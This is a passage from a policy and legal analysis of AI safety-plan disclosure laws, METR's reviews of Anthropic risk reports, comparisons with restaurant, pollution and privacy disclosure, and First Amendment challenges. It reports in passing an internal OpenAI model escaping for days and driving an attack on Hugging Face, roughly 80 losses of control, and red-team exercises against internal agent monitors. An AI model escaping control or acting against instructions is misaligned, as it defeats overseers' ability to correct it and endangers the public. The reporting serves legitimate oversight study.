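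This reason is serious because if METR had explained exactly which techniques were speeding up Anthropic's research, competitors could have copied them, and a faster race would leave everyone less time for safety. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any technical fact useful to a competitor, including facts that would alarm the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might stop the acceleration, which is close to the most important thing a legislator would want to know. He would have liked fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having even with them, and he wants Congress to subpoena the rest.

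METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but METR says they still have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The assessment also showed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In its August risk report, the company wrote that the speed-up from AI was significant but had not yet reached "a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have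 been more informative.

METR also reviewed that part separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought the early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models.

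The August sentence was probably not deceptive. It matched Anthropic's best guess, and a court would be reluctant to punish a company for wording that rounded 1.97 down. The sentence did leave out how unsure the company was, which would have mattered to someone trying to work out how close Anthropic was to a warning threshold. Under SB 53, an attorney general could call that omission misleading, but Anthropic would have a good defense because it privately believed the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

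### Models that never leave the building

Much of what developers don't disclose concerns models that only their own staff can use. Anthropic's most capable model in mid-July 2026 was one of these, and an internal OpenAI model was the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased model can still be dangerous, because someone can steal it, an employee can misuse it, and it can act against its instructions inside the company's own systems. METR argued as early as January 2025 that testing models just before release did not adequately manage the risk.

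Knowing about unreleased models can also change how people interpret public evidence. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks including the unreleased models makes that argument untenable and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

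The state laws require safety plans to cover internal use, but a plan contains only general procedures. California also receives confidential summaries about every three months, which is too infrequent to help much with an escape that lasts two and a half days.

METR has shown that outsiders can do better than this when companies cooperate. In a pilot study in February and March 2026, it assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* marks any redactions that mattered to its conclusions. But the pilot finished before OpenAI's agents began to misbehave in May, so one assessment a year would leave long periods without outside scrutiny.

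Visible redactions don't deceive readers, who can see that something is missing. Complete silence about an internal model is also usually lawful, unless a statute requires disclosure. The main risk under deception law is telling a half-truth. Bonta could argue that OpenAI did this by vouching for its monitoring without disclosing most of its roughly 80 losses of control. A company with bad news is therefore often safest saying nothing about it.

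### What the developer states too vaguely to test

Elm might promise to pause development if a model poses an unacceptable risk. It could never break that promise, because Elm decides what is unacceptable. Elm could instead promise to pause development if beginners using the model complete twice as many steps in a supervised laboratory trial as beginners using a search engine. An outsider who saw the results of the trial could then tell whether Elm had kept its promise.

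Real plans mostly resemble the vaguer version. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve plans against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the greatest risk it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. A plan scores 0% if it doesn't mention the subject and 25% if it partly addresses it. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

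| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

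Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have released, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own plans. For loss of control, most describe research they hope to do instead of safeguards they will use.

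These scores measure only what a company writes down, so a developer with excellent but unwritten safety practices scores badly, and one that sets its danger threshold far too high can still get credit for having a threshold. Aviation is also a demanding comparison for such a young industry. SaferAI had helped write the plan of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. Other graders rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which considers a broader range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Some companies have since changed their plans, including Anthropic, which replaced its plan in February 2026.

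The 54% in the bottom row may be the most useful figure. A company could get that score just by copying the best wording that any of the twelve already uses, so it is hard to argue that nobody yet knows how to write a more specific plan.

Documents that report results have a similar weakness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, including training data, computing power, tests, safeguards and effects on society. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little reward for a high one. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the indicators and the list of companies both changed, so not all of the fall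 reflects a loss of openness.

Most of the 13 tested their main models extensively, but they often described the tests in too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability, or the good behaviour, that the test is meant to measure.

Of the gaps in a safety plan, vagueness is the one deception law handles worst. Prosecutors can't prove that a company failed to do something it said it "may consider". They have a stronger basis for a case when a sentence is ambiguous, like the safeguard rule in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but a developer can avoid such arguments in future by making the rule vaguer. Only a legal requirement for how much detail a plan must contain, which New York's new office may set, would push developers to be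 more specific.

### What outsiders can't verify

Outsiders can easily check some of a plan's promises, such as whether a company shares its test results. xAI said in its plan that it would, then released Grok 4 without a model report. But most of what a plan describes happens inside the company, where outsiders can't see it. Stelling and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish a careful developer with a thin plan from a careless one with an impressive plan.

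METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* shows how much an outside expert can learn from documents alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. METR says Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter the review's conclusions.

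Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

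A "low" rating is less reassuring if the model is safe only because it isn't very capable, since the rating won't hold once the company builds a better one. People who read only Anthropic's report would also have thought better of the monitoring than those who had seen the missing examples.

Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but they could not independently check the evidence. Reviewers with more access have found errors. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report using additional non-public material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had miscounted an answer in a staff survey and that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. Anthropic promised to revise the public version.

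Attacking a safeguard often reveals more than reading about it. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and in October two reviewers from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Reading the companies' plans would not have revealed them.

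Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to assess the August risk report and gave it access to internal documents, staff messages and code, according to The Next Web. The model could search far more material than METR's staff could in October, but it was also one of the models whose trustworthiness the report was supposed to establish.

Cotra thinks much of the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies is premature, because an auditor needs a claim that is clear enough to be true or false, and companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about loss of control. Her objection applies less to simple facts, such as whether a test took place or a filter was on. For example, an outsider with access to Anthropic's systems could have caught the eleven-month gap in its filters.

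In principle, deception law covers false statements that outsiders can't verify, but someone first has to suspect that they're false. An attorney general could then subpoena Elm's records to find out whether its monitoring was off for a month. If Elm claims only that the risk is low, its records may not settle the question, since METR's specialists read Anthropic's internal report and could offer only a best guess.

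## Does mandatory disclosure change what companies do?

Even if outsiders can't fully check a safety plan, having to publish one might make a company more careful. The best evidence on this effect comes from other industries, where rules made companies publish simple measurements. Safety plans are more like website privacy policies, in which companies describe their own conduct. The FTC can punish false statements in those policies as deception.

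### Restaurant grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored kitchens before, but few diners saw the results. Only about a quarter of restaurants would have earned an A before the change. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hygiene scores rose and that diners began to favour cleaner restaurants. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, they found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Jin and Leslie concluded that kitchens had improved, because diners' moves to cleaner restaurants couldn't account for the whole fall.

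That 20% figure became a standard argument for disclosure, but it may be wrong. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history hit Southern California shortly before grading began. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak ended. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. A few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, so a short study can easily mistake chance for an effect of the policy. Their improved methods avoided that mistake but could have missed even a substantial benefit.

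Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in their reply, but conceded that the decline is clear only in comparison with central and northern California and is statistically insignificant in comparison with the rest of Southern California. The grades may still have prevented illness, but nobody has shown how much.

The other findings have held up better, although a higher score doesn't always mean a cleaner kitchen. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems with grading, including grade inflation in San Diego. Presentation also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants, and by a further 9% when Yelp added a prominent alert. Restaurants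 that got an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

### Pollution, tap water and minerals

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a closer parallel to AI safety, because the people at risk are mostly the factories' neighbours rather than their customers. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Shortly before the first figures came out, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%. Hamilton (1995) found that publicly traded companies that reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government published the data. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than their competitors did.

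Releases reported to the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by nearly half in about a decade, but it is hard to say how much of this the inventory caused. It covered the whole country at once, which left no comparison group, and Congress tightened air pollution law during the same period. Companies also calculate their own figures. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with government air monitors and found that large reported reductions didn't always match what the monitors measured. Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might have come from factories dropping below the reporting threshold.

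A study of tap water provides stronger evidence. A federal rule required larger water suppliers to mail customers a yearly report on contamination, but let smaller ones publish it less directly. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) compared the two groups in Massachusetts and estimated that mailing the reports cut violations of drinking water rules by 30% to 44%. Households usually can't switch water supplier, so the pressure to improve probably came from complaints, local politics or embarrassed managers. Safety plans might work the same way even if customers ignore them, as long as officials and employees don't.

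Mandatory reporting on conflict minerals has produced much less. A 2010 law made listed companies investigate whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Government Accountability Office found that in the first reports, filed in 2014, about two-thirds of the companies couldn't determine which country their minerals came from, and none could determine whether the minerals had financed armed groups. Companies can't report what they don't know, and a frontier AI developer may be equally unsure whether its model would sabotage a customer.

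### Privacy policies

In 1998 the FTC surveyed about 1,400 commercial websites and found that only 14% told visitors anything about how they used personal data. By 2000, 88% of a random sample of busy sites did so, although no general law yet required it. California began requiring privacy policies in 2004.

Facebook's case shows what the FTC could do when a company broke its privacy promises. In December 2009, Facebook changed its site so that information some users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends, became public. The FTC also alleged that when users limited their data to friends, any app those friends used could still access it. Facebook settled, and the order became final in August 2012. The company paid nothing because this was a first violation, but it had to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, get users' consent before overriding their settings, and hire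 an outside assessor every two years for 20 years.

About four months later, according to the FTC, Facebook removed a notice warning users that their friends' apps could collect their data. In 2014 it said it would end that access but gave existing apps another year and some developers longer. Around 270,000 people had installed one personality quiz, which collected data on up to 87 million users. Much of this data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The outside assessor, PwC, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. In March 2018 a whistleblower and several newspapers revealed what had happened.

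The FTC then accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion (about 9% of its 2018 revenue), create a privacy committee on its board and have Mark Zuckerberg personally certify its compliance. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the business model that had caused the violations.

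Solove and Hartzog (2014) argue that cases like this built a working body of law. Nearly all of them ended in settlements, but privacy lawyers studied them and advised clients accordingly. The FTC also pursued companies that hadn't broken a promise. In 2009 it acted against Sears, which had disclosed its extensive tracking of customers' browsing only deep inside a licence agreement. By then a company couldn't rely on fine print to excuse a practice that would surprise its customers.

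The objection to mandatory privacy disclosure is that a company could still collect almost any data if it said so clearly enough. Amos and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million privacy policies and found that the typical policy had more than doubled in length over two decades and become harder to read. In a 2014 Pew survey, 52% of American internet users wrongly thought that having a privacy policy meant a company kept all the data it collected confidential. A published safety plan could reassure people in the same way, whatever it contains.

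Both accounts are right, but about different companies. The system acted against Facebook, which had promised privacy, but would have done little about a competitor that made no such promise. Even with Facebook, it took a decade, a prior order and a whistleblower before the company paid anything.

### What the successful rules had in common

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) argue in *Full Disclosure* that disclosure works only if readers get the information when they are making a decision, understand it, and have both a reason and the ability to act on it. The company must then notice their response and find it easier to reduce the risk than to disguise it. For example, if diners see a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window and eat elsewhere, the owner may respond by cleaning the kitchen.

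Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, think mandatory disclosure seldom changes what companies do. They call it perhaps the "most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law". People face far too many disclosures to read, and even a clear document can't give an amateur the experience needed to make an unfamiliar decision. They mainly criticise rules meant to help ordinary people deal with specialists, such as those on mortgage forms and medical consent. Their argument gives strong reason to doubt that subscribers will compare safety plans, but it applies less to legislators, researchers and corporate buyers, who have the time and training to read them.

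Safety plans don't influence which chatbot most customers choose. Customers don't see the plans when they buy, the plans aren't graded on a common scale, and switching to another chatbot would hardly protect anyone from an epidemic that AI helped cause.

Employees may be better placed to act. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Fung and colleagues describe the same chain, with diners in place of job applicants. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, but competition for researchers is intense enough to make it plausible.

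### Did AI companies keep their voluntary promises?

The main study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the commitments they made from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50% (versions of the study give slightly different figures). Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17%, according to the study's summary, and most companies scored zero.

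A zero here means only that a company published no evidence of keeping the promise. The study can't establish what the companies would have done without the commitments. It does show that unchecked promises to the White House left the public unable to tell, for some commitments, whether most companies had kept them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model report until about three weeks later, saying that the first release had been experimental. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its own safety plan and reported several shortfalls, including a round of tests that it finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the effect on safety minimal. In the next version of the plan, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six because it thought the old schedule led to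 rushed tests.

In this small example, Anthropic missed a target and then relaxed it. Its reason was sensible, and few readers would have learned of the lapse if the company hadn't reported it.

### How the companies have revised their plans

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all added commitments since the start of 2025, and all three have made some of their promises depend on what competitors do.

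| Revision | Added | Loosened or removed | Reason given for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 | Security levels for each danger threshold; a threshold for harmful manipulation; reviews before some large internal deployments | Adoption may depend on whether other developers take similar steps | Precautions do less good unless the whole field adopts them |
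| Anthropic, March and May 2025 | A threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance; sophisticated insiders excluded from its current security standard | Needless complexity; the threats in question depend little on insiders stealing the model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Research on sandbagging, self-replication and other risks | Persuasion no longer a tracked risk; safeguards may be lowered if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Other policies cover persuasion; a competitor's release can change the overall risk |
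| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; a public list of dated safety goals | The implied promise to pause; protection against theft by states becomes a recommendation for the whole industry | One company's pause could leave less careful companies in front |

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety plan attracted the most criticism. The company had described the plan as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that readers took this as a promise to pause, although an escape clause already let Anthropic lower its precautions if competitors were doing less. The new version drops the promise and removes radiological and nuclear risks from the plan without explanation, but it keeps the existing safeguards.

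Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, a laboratory trial it sponsored on biological risk gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the highest security standards looked impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic said it could have defined those standards to be easy to meet, but thought that would defeat their purpose. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition".

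Williams and Freund argue that the old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A strict promise can therefore make a company's tests less trustworthy. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep, but they worry that competitors will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some of them now consider all such commitments worthless.

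Anthropic has since shown that a company can pause without having promised to, taking steps that nobody could have held it to beforehand. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

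OpenAI's written thresholds seem to have influenced its decision to pause work on Astra in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible "critical" rating as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company held back its largest training run and introduced monitoring that takes about 20% extra computing power. OpenAI also admitted that this monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. In September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold and so needed stronger safeguards.

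OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the plan, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited its models. A plan can evidently affect expensive decisions, at least once a company accepts that its model is dangerous. But the plan didn't lead OpenAI to watch the right model before the attack.

### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

Suppose Elm, the invented developer from earlier sections, is deciding whether to promise that outside biologists will test every new model. It releases four models a year and thinks each has a one-in-twenty chance of missing the test for a defensible reason, such as the biologists dropping out. If Elm admits the breach, it could face at most $3 million in fines under the three state laws combined the first time. Its expected fines are therefore $600,000 a year, which is small for a company with $600 million in revenue. Elm might accept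 that cost to impress business customers.

If a court instead counted one violation for each of Elm's California users, the maximum penalty would be $3 billion and the expected cost would be as much as $600 million a year. A judge is unlikely to impose a penalty that large for an honest lapse, but Elm's lawyers would still tell it to promise tests "where appropriate". The large penalties needed to deter lying can also discourage an honest company from making specific promises.

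Research on company forecasts gives some support to the worry that companies disclose less when they can be sued over what they publish. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied hundreds of companies that shareholders had sued over their disclosures, and found that the companies published less afterwards. However, Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) found that companies issued more earnings forecasts when court rulings made lawsuits more likely, and fewer when rulings made them less likely. One explanation is that warning investors early reduces the later fall in share price that they might sue over. A developer gets little comparable protection from being specific in a safety plan.

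It is harder to find this effect in the AI companies' own revisions. Anthropic dropped its pause promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which may look suspicious. But it blamed competition, unreliable tests and slow governments, and it had already relaxed its testing schedule in 2024, when no AI safety statute bound it. The other two companies likewise explained their conditional promises by pointing to competitors. A company that feared lawsuits might not say so, of course. Still, nothing these companies have published shows that legal exposure caused them to weaken a plan. (The same caution applies to good news. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards and how it discloses incidents, two days after California sued it, and that doesn't prove the suit was the cause.)

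The law has clearly influenced how Anthropic arranges its documents. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company calls the policy voluntary and says it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that differ or go further, so that the policy stays focused on the worst risks. SB 53's duty to follow a plan most naturally applies to the compliance document, so the duty may not cover some of Anthropic's more ambitious goals. False statements in either document could still break the law if they concern catastrophic risk.

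Legislators can respond in three ways, each addressing a different part of the problem. First, they can require minimum content, so that Elm can't omit outside testing or promise it only "where appropriate". New York could do this through its power to specify how much detail a plan needs, but a company could still describe a low standard in detail.

Disclosure laws can also make companies explain changes to their safety plans. SB 53 already requires a published justification for any material change, and Anthropic keeps a public log of every version. The log shows, for example, that Anthropic relaxed a standard's rule on insiders eight days before announcing that Claude Opus 4 would need to meet that standard. Readers can then judge the company's explanation. But a company can still weaken its plan if it has a plausible reason, and it will have one as long as its competitors do less.

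The remaining option is to protect honest forecasts. Since 1995, American securities law has protected companies that predict their earnings, provided they add meaningful warnings or don't know that the prediction is false. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology companies issued more forecasts in the year after the law passed. SB 53's good-faith exception similarly protects statements about risk, but it doesn't excuse a company that breaks its plan.

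A law could let developers label some items as goals and others as commitments, and punish a missed goal only if the company never meant to pursue it. Anthropic already uses such labels. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that would find ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It gave a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October. If missing the deadline could have led to penalties, a lawyer would probably have deleted the date. Companies might label everything a goal, so a legislature would also have to say which precautions must be commitments.

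## Does free speech law allow the government to require safety plans?

The more precisely a legislature specifies what a safety plan must contain, the more it dictates what a company publishes. In the United States, the First Amendment protects companies as well as people, including their right to say nothing. A developer could therefore ask a court to strike down the duty to publish. The developer could also argue that a state cannot punish it for its own statements in a public debate about AI, even if some of them were misleading.

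### How courts test a duty to publish

Judges apply one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain for legislators.

| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
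| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Hard to predict |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome | The law usually survives |

The most lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement. Philip Zauderer told women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but not that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs, reasoning that an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts about his services. Courts later used the same test for warnings about cigarettes and sugar, and for labels showing where meat came from.

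*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the *Zauderer* test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority added that it wasn't questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long accepted.

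Since then, judges have disagreed about what makes a fact controversial. The Ninth Circuit upheld a city's notice about radiation from mobile phones, but later struck down cancer warnings for two chemicals, acrylamide and glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. If scientific disagreement is enough to make a statement controversial, that would cover a statement that an AI model might cause a catastrophe, but not a statement that the developer ran ten tests.

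### Why a court blocked reports on hate speech

A 2022 California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. Each company had to say whether it defined six categories of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and supply any definitions. It also had to describe its policies on each category and count the posts it had flagged. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information could face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., formerly Twitter, sued over the law.

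Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the category reports were probably unconstitutional. They weren't commercial speech, because they didn't propose a sale, weren't advertisements, and the companies had no economic motive for writing them. California argued that it only wanted transparency about existing policies, and that a company without a policy on hate speech could say so. Smith answered, "transparency into what?" A company takes a political position when it decides whether posts about election fraud are misinformation, and writing that position into a policy doesn't make it commercial.

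California also said the reports would help people choose a platform. Smith pointed out that some customers might also like to know the political affiliations of a platform's managers, and a state surely couldn't require platforms to disclose them for that reason. He applied strict scrutiny, and California didn't argue that the reporting requirement could survive it. The digital rights group EFF (2024) had urged the court to treat moderation decisions as inherently subjective, although it saw a significant public interest in openness about them.

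The decision didn't cover the duty to post terms of service, which X Corp. didn't challenge on appeal. The court also didn't decide whether a state can make companies describe how they enforce their rules, such as when a human reviews an automated decision.

### Comparing a safety plan

Suppose Elm challenges SB 53. In its safety plan, Elm says that outside biologists test every model, that it delays a release if the results are bad enough, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. The testing and the delay are facts about what Elm does, but the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable is an opinion.

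Elm would argue that SB 53 compels controversial speech because it forces the company into a debate that divides experts. A company that thinks talk of rogue AI is nonsense must still publish a document that treats loss of control as worth planning for. California would reply that Elm can write in its plan that it considers the danger negligible, and that procedures for guarding model weights are hardly a political issue. The reply is fair, but *X Corp.* weakens it, because AB 587 wasn't saved by letting companies report that they had no policy.

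Elm's best argument is that the safety plan is only weakly linked to a commercial transaction. SB 53 is meant to inform the public and the government, not customers in particular. That makes its bans on false statements easier to enforce, but it also makes the plan look less like commercial speech. The plan also covers internal models, which nobody can buy.

Requiring a model report on a released product is easier to defend. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled that drug makers' price reports to Oregon were commercial speech because they contained "product-specific economic information" about drugs on sale, according to the court summary attached to a Supreme Court petition by the industry's trade group (PhRMA, 2026).

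Another 2024 Ninth Circuit case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, may be a closer parallel to safety plans than *X Corp.* California had required online services to report on the risk that children would see harmful content and on how the services would reduce it. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, the court applied strict scrutiny because the state was making businesses "opine on and mitigate" that risk. The reports would have gone to the attorney general in confidence, so a legislature can't avoid strict scrutiny just by keeping a document from the public.

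But the judges in *NetChoice* objected mainly to making companies decide which speech is harmful, and they suggested that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. That distinction would help California defend the parts of SB 53 on stolen model weights and escaping agents. It is less clear whether it would help with the part on biological risk, since Elm would partly be describing which answers its chatbot withholds.

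### The climate ruling

On 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

The court let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges treated these disclosures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's operations that matter to investors. The judges compared the disclosures to "product warnings in capital markets". They applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

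The court found two other requirements probably unconstitutional. One would have made companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, which they would often have had to estimate. The other was all of SB 261. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected that companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their strategy.

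A developer's safety documents contain both kinds of material. Elm's list of completed tests resembles an emissions figure, while its conclusion that a model poses little catastrophic risk looks more like a climate risk forecast. California's best argument is that Elm would be describing a danger from its own product, and that SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments the company has already done. Investors would also have an interest in this information, since a serious accident could cost them billions.

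In finding that SB 261 failed strict scrutiny, the court said California could have regulated emissions directly instead. This reasoning is awkward for supporters of disclosure, many of whom favour it because it is milder than regulation. It implies that a state might have the power to order a company to fix a danger but not to make it publish an opinion about that danger.

These rulings are preliminary. A trial judge must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can survive without the part on suppliers and customers, and WilmerHale expected the losing parties to seek further review.

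### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The closest case involving an AI developer concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. xAI sued in December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

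On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his decision at length. Bernal thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries would help customers compare models. A customer might want to know, for instance, whether a developer had trained its model on medical data. He found nothing in the statute to support xAI's argument that California was trying to influence its models' political views.

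Bernal was tempted to call the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements. He warned of a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win later, perhaps by showing that the summaries do little to help customers.

xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta replied in July that the required facts are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, took California's side that month. It argues in Knight Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* that governments should have substantial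 leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. A win for California would help SB 53 somewhat, although customers can more easily use facts about training data than a plan for stopping thieves.

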